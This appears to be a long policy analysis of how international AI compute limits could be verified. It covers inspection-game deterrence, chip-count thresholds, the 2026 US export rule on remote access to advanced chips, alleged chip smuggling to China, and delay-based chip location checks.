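The formulas so far take the violation as given, but a real operator chooses whether, when and how to cheat based on what the inspector is likely to do. Mathematicians call this kind of contest an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the field to work on arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats the problem as a statistical test in which the inspected party acts strategically.

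Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, give a condition for deterrence that includes false alarms. Let d be the operator's gain if nobody detects the violation, b its net loss if somebody does, f the cost of a false alarm to an honest operator and α the probability of one. A violator can expect (1 − P)d − Pb, while an honest operator can expect −αf. Honesty pays at least as well when

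Pb ≥ (1 − P)d + αf

If there are no false alarms, a 50 per cent chance of detection is needed to deter an operator that would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10 per cent is enough. False alarms raise the required probability because they make honesty less attractive.

A violator that has trained a forbidden model may be able to keep it after the inspectors find out. The net loss b is then the penalty minus the gain, so the detection probability times the penalty must be at least equal to the gain, again assuming no false alarms. With the 28 per cent chance of detection from four random visits a year, the penalty would have to be more than three and a half times the gain.

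These conditions are hard to quantify. A cloud company's profit from an illegal customer is fairly easy to estimate, and a fine or the loss of future chip supplies could exceed it. But a government that expected a decisive military advantage from a model might accept any penalty that other states could credibly threaten. The IAEA calls deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, although it expects deterrence to be stronger when the agency is better able to detect violations. Where no penalty is large enough to deter a violation, inspections can still give other states early warning.

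Inspectors can deter cheating more effectively by announcing their procedure and committing to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. They can publish how often they will inspect on average and what counts as an alarm, but keep the dates secret. The operator can then work out that cheating would leave it worse off. In the version of the game that *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses, an operator facing such a commitment acts legally as long as the inspector has inspections left.

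That condition is a problem for schemes with a fixed annual quota. If the operator knows that inspectors will come exactly four times a year and the fourth visit is in August, it can break the rules for the rest of the year without being inspected. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, conclude that a fixed number of inspections has no deterrent effect in their model. They compare it with a scheme that fixes only the expected number, so that another visit is always possible. Such a scheme may cost more, because inspectors would need enough staff and money for a year in which chance produces more visits than usual.

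The right schedule also depends on how delay causes harm. If the danger is the completion of a training run, detection a day after completion may be of little use. If an operator is illegally running a finished model, each extra day adds to the harm, so the inspector wants the shortest expected delay before detection. *On the Distribution of Unannounced Interim Inspections in Time*, a study of unannounced visits to European nuclear facilities, assumes that harm grows with each day of delay. Krieger and Avenhaus found that the best achievable expected delay was the same under two ways of planning inspections, so inspectors could choose whichever was easier to organise and pay for.

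Avenhaus and Okada show that when timing makes no difference to the two sides' payoffs, the inspector can wait until the last stage to raise an alarm, since waiting only brings more information. Inspectors would have the same reason to wait under an AI agreement without a time limit.

### Routine, random and challenge inspections

Routine inspections suit known sites, where they establish the inventory, renew the seals and keep long violations from going unnoticed. Random visits at short notice make short violations risky, but operators may object because such visits also make inspectors' access to secrets less predictable. The IAEA has dealt with this problem at uranium enrichment plants through limited frequency unannounced access, which lets its inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, within limits that protect the technology. Data centres could have similar rules about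 where inspectors may go and what they may see.

Inspectors would probably make few visits by the standards of the formula above. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. If the agency spread them evenly and at random, a 30-day violation would have roughly a 17 per cent chance of coinciding with one. In practice it concentrates on the more sensitive sites and uses seals, cameras and remote monitoring between visits.

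Inspectors can miss an undeclared site however often they visit the declared ones. In some states that had agreed to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, undeclared material and activities turned up at places the state had never listed. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to get better at checking that declarations were complete as well as correct, and the programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

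An AI inspectorate would have to search for hidden clusters in several ways. Baker and colleagues suggest examining suppliers' documents, looking for waste heat in infrared images and inspecting data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start the search with several years of sales records from chip and server makers. It also raises the possibility of sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, in case somebody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

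Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a site's power use with what its declared chips should need. This could reveal a large hidden cluster on the same power supply, but a comparison accurate only to within 5 per cent could miss about 5,000 extra chips at a site with 100,000.

When such evidence points to a particular place, inspectors need a right to go there. In a challenge inspection, one state accuses another and demands a visit. But the states that know most about a violation may prefer to stay silent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have historically not called for formal challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. This is plausible, since the accuser risks retaliation and may still not get a clear finding. The paper gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the silence is due to patrons and how much to weak evidence or the wish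 to protect intelligence sources.

The IAEA can start a special inspection without waiting for an accusation if it finds a state's information inadequate, although it has to consult the state first. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and have an unexplained anomaly in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, again without an accusation. Their proposed organisation would look for anomalies by monitoring power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use.

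An automatic trigger needs a very low rate of false alarms. A trigger that assessed 1,000 sites every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce 120 false alarms a year. If there were one real violation that year and the trigger had a 90 per cent chance of catching it, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Without the published error rates for power monitoring that Ansari looked for, nobody can yet say whether 1 per cent is achievable.

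A powerful patron could also try to influence the inspection trigger before anyone uses it, by arguing for a high threshold or withholding data the trigger depends on. But it would have to do so during negotiations over a general rule, without knowing which of its friends the rule would later expose. Once the rule is in force, a state that wanted to block the inspection of a friend would have to object openly.

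### What quantity of chips would be significant

Governments set the existing computing-power thresholds for other purposes. The American threshold, about 760 H100s, is a licensing limit for serving Chinese companies. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations but does not forbid such training. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers to report these figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

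The parties to an agreement could instead start from the amount of training they want to prevent and work out how many chips it would take. The European figure of 10^25 operations can serve as an example. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed on 8-bit numbers does about 790 trillion operations a second, so it would need about 147,000 days to reach that figure. A thousand H100s would need 147 days, and a hundred would need four years.

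How many chips count as a significant quantity therefore depends on how long they can run. Half the chips needed for a training run can often do the job in twice the time, whereas waiting does not turn half the plutonium needed for a bomb into enough. An agreement would have to choose S and T together. To stop people from running a dangerous model that already existed, it would also need a separate and probably much smaller S, because running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it.

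The number changes as algorithms improve, because developers can then train an equally capable model with less computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, says in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work that states will therefore eventually have to adjust which chips they count as AI hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues design their proposals in *Verification for International AI Governance* to work even if algorithms improve rapidly.

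Regulators may instead want to raise a threshold. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 operations. That makes sense if the aim is to identify the most advanced models of the day. But a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, even while the largest training runs keep growing.

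If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a dangerous model every year, a significant quantity of 1,000 chips would shrink to 125 in three years, and the sample needed at a site with 100,000 chips would grow from 300 to about 2,370. Faster chips would reduce the quantity further, since each missing chip could do more work. If the quantity fell to 10 chips, inspectors would have to check about a quarter of the site's chips at every visit, and might do better to count them all or have the chips report on themselves.

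## Export licences and checks on who uses the chips

Inspectors can count chips only if they can enter the building. US officials have no general right to enter foreign data centres, so American export controls rely mostly on buyers' and sellers' promises about the chips and on the penalties for breaking those promises.

### A chain of promises

A company that wants to ship advanced chips works out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the chip, the destination, the user and the use. If it does, it applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve or set conditions. The buyer usually signs an end-user statement declaring where and for what purpose it will use the chips and promising not to pass them on without permission. The seller checks the buyer against government lists and looks for what BIS calls red flags, such as a company with no history in computing that suddenly orders thousands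 of servers. After delivery, officials or the seller's auditors may visit the site to see whether the chips are there.

The visit is the only check in which anyone looks at the chips, and it shows only where they are that day. For the rest of the year the government depends on the buyer's fear of punishment. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from American goods unless the supplier gets a licence.

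The condition for deterrence in the previous section gives a rough idea of how well the fines deter smuggling. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit of 20 per cent of the shipment's value and keeps it even if caught. A fine of twice the shipment's value then deters a smuggler who expects at least a 10 per cent chance of detection. If the profit equals the shipment's value, the chance has to be at least 50 per cent. Both figures assume that the government can collect the fine, which is doubtful if the buyer is a shell company that closes once the chips have moved on.

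### Servers that allegedly went to China

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were a senior vice president of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, one of its sales managers in Taiwan and a contractor. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that two of them directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China. Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge, said that the alleged conduct broke its own rules and that it was cooperating with the investigation.

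In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an FBI official accuses three defendants of fabricating documents, hiding the real customers behind another company and setting out fake equipment to satisfy auditors. If the allegations are true, the scheme got past nearly every check. Nuclear inspectors have long had to look for dummy items, which a visitor who only counts boxes will miss. The charges also involve a senior person at the seller, and customer checks offer little protection if someone with authority over the sale wants the customer to pass.

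The alleged diversion took place in 2024 and 2025, and the charges became public in March 2026. Investigators may have known about it much earlier, but whoever had the chips could have finished a large training run within a few months.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers worth more than $300 million to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

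US officials have also looked into Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had made its own inquiry and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. The suspicions are unproven. Even a perfect count of a cloud company's chips would not settle such a case, because an undeclared customer could be using chips that are all where they should be.

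### How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, used a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

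Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a newer and larger estimate. It covers all chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 and counts them in H100 equivalents, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for 2024. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100 equivalents.

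The low end of Epoch AI's range is therefore close to the number of smuggled chips for which there is already some evidence, although part of that evidence is accusations not tested in court. The high end depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed, which is very hard to know. The traced chips equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. On these figures, smuggled chips would provide about a fifth of the country's computing power at the low end and more than half at the high end.

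Customs records offer a partial check on smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smugglers declaring servers on arrival in China but not on departure from Malaysia. However, two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as one country leaving out goods in transit, and the server figures include machines without controlled chips.

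Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is hundreds of times the roughly 760 H100s at which the new American rule starts to apply. Chinese companies could also get round the controls without smuggling, by renting the chips abroad, as ByteDance did in Malaysia and Norway. Until November 2026, most of the industry believed this was legal.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to address both problems in January 2025 by limiting how many chips each country could buy. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), buyers in 18 allied countries could have bought unlimited quantities, unless their parent company came from an arms-embargoed country. Buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country had a default allocation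 of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to double that by making security commitments to the United States.

Small buyers did not need a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, on condition that they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

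Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that week that it would not enforce the rule. No new system replaced it for the next 18 months. With a national cap, officials can check compliance from shipments without knowing what happens inside each data centre. But the cap treats an honest Polish university and a front company in the same country alike, and several governments friendly to the United States resented being in the middle group.

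### What the November rule covers

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS collects comments. Its main addition to the export regulations is section 744.24. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Computing power for companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there also counts. BIS decides on applications case by case.

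National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold of 12 million TPP into numbers of chips. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre goes over the limit with its 758th H100.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

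By this measure, the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would be 108 times the threshold. The 2,000 or more B200s that its Singapore subsidiary Spring rents from Nscale in Norway are about six times the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of its top speed would take about 194 days to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. A customer willing to wait that long could therefore train a fairly large model without exceeding the American threshold, but a company that rents 2,000 H100s for an afternoon appears to exceed it.

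An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own sites, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. But the law firm also says the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to separate Chinese companies. For example, two companies that each rent 400 H100s at the same site would exceed the threshold only if their rentals were counted together.

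A customer could also rent from several operators. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. Each operator is below the threshold, but the customer has 2,100 chips. If the customer connects the three sites to train one model, the sites might count as linked, but the operators might not know about one another.

The rule also concerns companies other than the customer who signs the contract. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the indirect arrangements that BIS has in mind: a customer from outside China might train a model for a Chinese company, take part in training one or provide models to it. The last of these could affect many ordinary software businesses that have customers in China and run their models in foreign data centres.

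Section 744.24 does not apply to data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review observes, because nobody has exported the chips in them. The section would not stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Texas, though the company would need a licence to rent them in Norway. It is therefore not a general ban on Chinese use of American chips. Treating the two places differently makes some sense, because American authorities can reach a data centre in Texas with a court order.

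### When the customer changes after delivery

Earlier licensing rules dealt mainly with the moment of sale. Under the November rule, the party that holds the chips needs a new authorisation to start using them for a purpose that section 744.24 restricts, even if it took no part in the original export. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay where they are. The term covers any change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country.

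According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), sellers must include a written notice with any shipment made without a licence, stating that the recipient needs BIS's permission before it provides computing power above the threshold to a restricted company. The notice makes it hard for the recipient to plead ignorance later, but BIS still has to learn of any change in use from the operator, a whistleblower or its own investigation.

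Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then is not enough. BIS has not defined the "significant volume" of computing power that triggers this duty, although the 12 million threshold is the obvious candidate. It also has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting when the deadline passes. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists this among several open questions.

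### The exemption for recommender systems

An operator does not need a licence under section 744.24 if it provides the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, which is software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content. One example is the system that selects the next video on TikTok. A system that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. An operator that relies on the exemption must report the restricted company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks the operator has carried out.

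BIS grants the exemption because it considers that recommending videos and products does not pose the same threat to national security. However, it is hard to establish that the customer does nothing else. The same chips can rank videos by day and train a language model at night, and counting them would not reveal the difference. The exemption therefore depends on the customer's description of its work, unless the operator can check it by technical means.

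The scope of the exemption is unclear. According to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, BIS's introduction to the rule seems to give data centres that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, whereas the regulation itself exempts them with no time limit. The difference matters to companies that lease data centres to ByteDance. Katten advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

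### Five more countries and the Emirates

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient wants them for. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. When it reviews an application, it will take into account how well the country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with BIS.

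Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This gives BIS a record of what arrived and who was supposed to receive it. Aolani Cloud belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and that parent would not qualify it for the exemption. It would need a licence for new chips because they are going to Malaysia, and section 744.24 would also apply because of ByteDance.

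Law firms disagree about whether the rule changes anything for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight describe a new licence requirement, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the favourable treatment that BIS gave the country in July 2026. Legal 500's account fits the earlier record better, because Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) shows that the July rule kept an existing licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted approved organisations from it. The approved organisations include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other applicants need a licence but can expect to get one.

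Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have approval for only 270 days. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) reports that it expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. The companies must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new decision, so the government can review them again before their next large orders. None of these approvals overrides section 744.24, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi would still need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

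### What a supplier is supposed to know

Almost everything in section 744.24 depends on whether the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty, and the authorities can infer knowledge from evidence that a company deliberately ignored the facts. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) points out that the same standard applies in other areas of American security law, such as the ban on sales to certain military users and the Treasury's restrictions on investment abroad.

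BIS has described what a careful supplier does, but has not put a percentage on "high probability". The supplier should obtain the foreign data centre's own customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. These checks must cover whether persons from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships the chips.

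Suppose a server maker wants to sell to a data centre in Europe. The operator's records show that a Singapore company rents 2,000 B200s there, and the server maker asks who owns that company. If the owner is a Chinese group, the sale needs a licence. If the operator says its customers' names are confidential, the server maker must treat this as a warning. It can look for evidence elsewhere, apply for a licence or give up the sale, but it can no longer ship the servers and claim ignorance.

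A supplier must ask who uses the chips, trace the customer's ownership up to the ultimate owner, keep the records and refuse to sell while serious doubts remain. These duties are a workable definition of the control that a government can reasonably ask of a supplier. The supplier doesn't have to guarantee that no customer will ever lie, and under section 744.24 it is judged on its knowledge at the time of the transaction. Trade-secret law similarly requires an owner to take "reasonable measures", but BIS has spelled out much more of what counts as reasonable.

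The presumption also changes operators' incentives. Before, a supplier could gain from asking few questions, because an ignorant supplier was hard to prosecute. Now an operator that stays silent may lose its chips, so honest operators have a reason to collect information they might otherwise not have wanted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information. Katten recommends new clauses that forbid restricted use and resale and give the operator the right to audit, suspend or cut off a customer. If operators adopt and use such clauses, they can keep checking whether customers are honouring the promises they made at the time of sale.

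A dishonest operator, however, would do better to give a false answer than to stay silent. If the documents are convincing and there are no other red flags, the supplier has no knowledge of the restricted use and can ship without a licence under section 744.24. Lying would be illegal, but the operator already plans to break the law. The people charged in March allegedly supplied plenty of documents. If BIS suspects a particular customer, it can narrow this gap by informing the supplier that sales to that customer need a licence. The supplier then cannot claim to have believed the paperwork.

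### Whether BIS can regulate a service

The most serious legal objection is that BIS may lack the authority to do part of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time is a service, and BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover such services. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed one.

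BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. On its face, the regulation requires a licence for moving chips to a data centre with a certain kind of customer, not for renting them out, and governments have long restricted goods according to their intended use. BIS's argument is strong where an American company is about to ship chips to an operator that it knows will serve ByteDance. It is weaker where a foreign operator bought its chips lawfully years ago and takes on a new customer, because BIS then has to treat the new rental as a transfer of the chips.

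The 90-day requirement for existing services has the weakest legal basis, since it can apply even if neither the chips nor the customers have changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition these licences would lift. That may be why the threatened penalty for non-compliance is a restriction on future exports, over which BIS has much clearer authority.

Congress could settle whether renting out chips is a transfer. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law when the rule came out in November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with sales and would not settle the question about renting. It would give Congress time to review and block exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries,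 much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, but it then still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

### Whether the rentals were already illegal

BIS also claims that some of these rentals have broken the law since 2023. A rule from October of that year required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now says that the rule always covered chips shipped on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was the data centre's exclusive remote user or its primary one, meaning that it used more than 50 per cent of the computing power. BIS invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

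The two tests catch different arrangements. A Chinese company that rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre is the primary user, but its chips are far below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. One that rents 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data centre is not the primary user, but its chips total about 13 times the threshold. On BIS's reading, the first arrangement could have been illegal for three years, while the second needed no licence under the 50 per cent test.

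Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, with good reason. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing as a service, and BIS's older advice supported the opposite reading. National Law Review describes how companies built data centres in Southeast Asia to supply Chinese customers, on the understanding that this was lawful under BIS's enforcement practice. In BIS's favour, "for" is broader than "to", and a data centre built entirely for one Chinese company is hard to distinguish from a purchase on that company's behalf. A court might accept BIS's reading for future cases but still refuse to punish a company that had no fair warning of it.

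The dispute has practical effects even if BIS never brings a case. An operator that applies for a licence by February has to describe its existing Chinese customers, and may in doing so admit to what BIS considers a past violation. Some operators will probably prefer to say nothing, and BIS would then not get the information the licences were meant to provide.

### Whether anyone can enforce it

BIS now has much more work to do. It must decide on licences for existing services within 90 days, handle applications for five more countries, read monthly reports and judge whether customer checks at data centres around the world were good enough. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

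Supporters of the rule can reply that it moves much of the work to suppliers. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so BIS can put pressure on them far more easily than on hundreds of foreign operators. Governments that tolerate evasion also face possible import restrictions and stricter export rules. Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" in a statement that AP quotes, and said it gives no service or support to diverted systems. Lack of support may well make smuggled chips less reliable and more expensive to run. But if Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is anywhere near right, buyers still thought them worth having.

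Suppliers are also limited as enforcers because they lose money when they refuse a sale and see mainly the documents that the operator chooses to give them. BIS can compare those documents with monthly reports, customs data and company registers, which should expose careless lies. But it would not detect a consistent set of false documents unless it also had evidence from the hardware itself, such as a reliable report of each chip's location.

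## Checking where chips are

A reliable report of a chip's location would give BIS evidence that does not depend on the buyer's paperwork. The methods phones use to find their location are not good enough. Satellite signals often fail to get through a data centre's walls, and someone can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Internet addresses are easy to disguise. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that somebody could have routed the traffic through China from another country, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. A smuggler could likewise make chips in China appear to be in Malaysia.

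Most proposals for locating chips involve measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers very quickly must be near the sender. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this as the most promising approach.

### Timing a reply

Suppose a licence allows a chip to be in Malaysia and nowhere else. The check starts from a landmark, a trusted server whose location the inspector already knows. The landmark sends the chip a challenge containing a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature. The landmark then uses the matching public key to confirm that this particular chip signed this particular number, and records how long the reply took. Because the signal has covered the distance twice, the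 chip's distance d from the landmark has an upper limit:

d ≤ v × t / 2

The chip can be at most vt/2 from the landmark, where t is the time between challenge and reply and v is the speed of the signal. Light travels at about 300,000 km a second, so a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the landmark. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is 100 km.

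An inspector who wants proof should use the larger figure, because a cheat could send the signal by microwave, which travels through air at almost the full speed of light. A chip 150 km away could then appear to be within 100 km.

Signing also takes time. If a chip needs 2 milliseconds to sign, the limit grows by 300 km. The inspector can subtract the signing time, but only as much as the chip is certain to need. If the inspector subtracts 2 milliseconds and the chip can sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could be 150 km outside the calculated limit.

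Replies over the internet are slower than the formula predicts, because cables take detours and messages wait in queues. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post, warns that changing levels of congestion could cause false alarms. Repeating the check helps a good deal, because congestion can only delay a reply. The inspector can therefore send many challenges and rely on the fastest answer.

Even a loose limit can be useful. Suppose a chip near Kuala Lumpur replies to a landmark in Singapore in 7 milliseconds, which puts it within 1,050 km of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds. The chip therefore isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still, though it could be in the parts of Indonesia within 1,050 km of Singapore. A second landmark would narrow the area, because the chip must be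 within range of both.

### What a cheat can and cannot do

A buyer who has moved the chip to China can delay its reply, but that only increases the maximum distance the chip could be from the landmark. The chip cannot reply early, because it has to sign a random number that it has not yet received. An ordinary computer placed in Malaysia to answer the landmark would lack the secret key, so it would have to forward each challenge to China and wait for the signature.

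Very slow replies give the inspector almost no information about where a chip is. The farthest point on Earth is about 20,000 km away, and light could travel there and back in 133 milliseconds, so a reply that takes that long could come from anywhere. AI Frontiers points out that such a broad result would be suspicious. An inspector should therefore require a reply fast enough to rule out China, rather than only check that the chip could be in Malaysia.

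This protection applies to the upper limit on distance. Some programs instead estimate a chip's position by comparing its delays from several landmarks with typical delays, which makes them easier to fool. A chip in China could delay its reply to each landmark by a different amount, so that the differences between the measured delays matched those of a chip in Malaysia. If the program treated the remaining delay as network congestion, it would place the chip in Malaysia.

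Like any attestation, the scheme fails if somebody copies the secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. A specialist told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores the key on the chip itself, where it is small and hard to reach. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 1,000 chips has to extract 1,000 keys, unless a flaw makes them all easy to read.

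In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. That is promising, but telling a few chips apart is much easier than recognising one among hundreds of thousands, and a cheat may learn to imitate a fingerprint.

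### How accurate the checks are

Researchers have demonstrated the use of signal delays to verify the location of Nvidia's H100 chips, with Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Since existing servers were enough, an inspector may not need to build a separate network of them.

Published figures for accuracy differ. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, attributes a best-case figure of about 20 miles (32 km) to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for mandatory checks, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which also favours them, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km). The figures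 are compatible, since a best case should be better than a median.

The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that a median error of 60 miles (about 97 km) is small enough to identify the country almost perfectly. That is reasonable for a chip in Singapore or Norway, far from China, but less convincing for one in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, because half of all estimates would be off by more than 60 miles. The method also cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, as Voltgrid News notes, so an agreement that limited the number of chips at each site would need another way to count them.

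The costs look modest. AI Frontiers cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. At that price, the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about 2.5 per cent of the $510 million in servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants helped send to China. Updating the chips' built-in software might add less than $1 million. CSET concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest of the main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

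### What a location does not reveal

Knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group that opposes compulsory tracking, notes that a server in Singapore might belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection. The objection is correct, because every chip in ByteDance's Malaysian cluster could pass its location checks for years.

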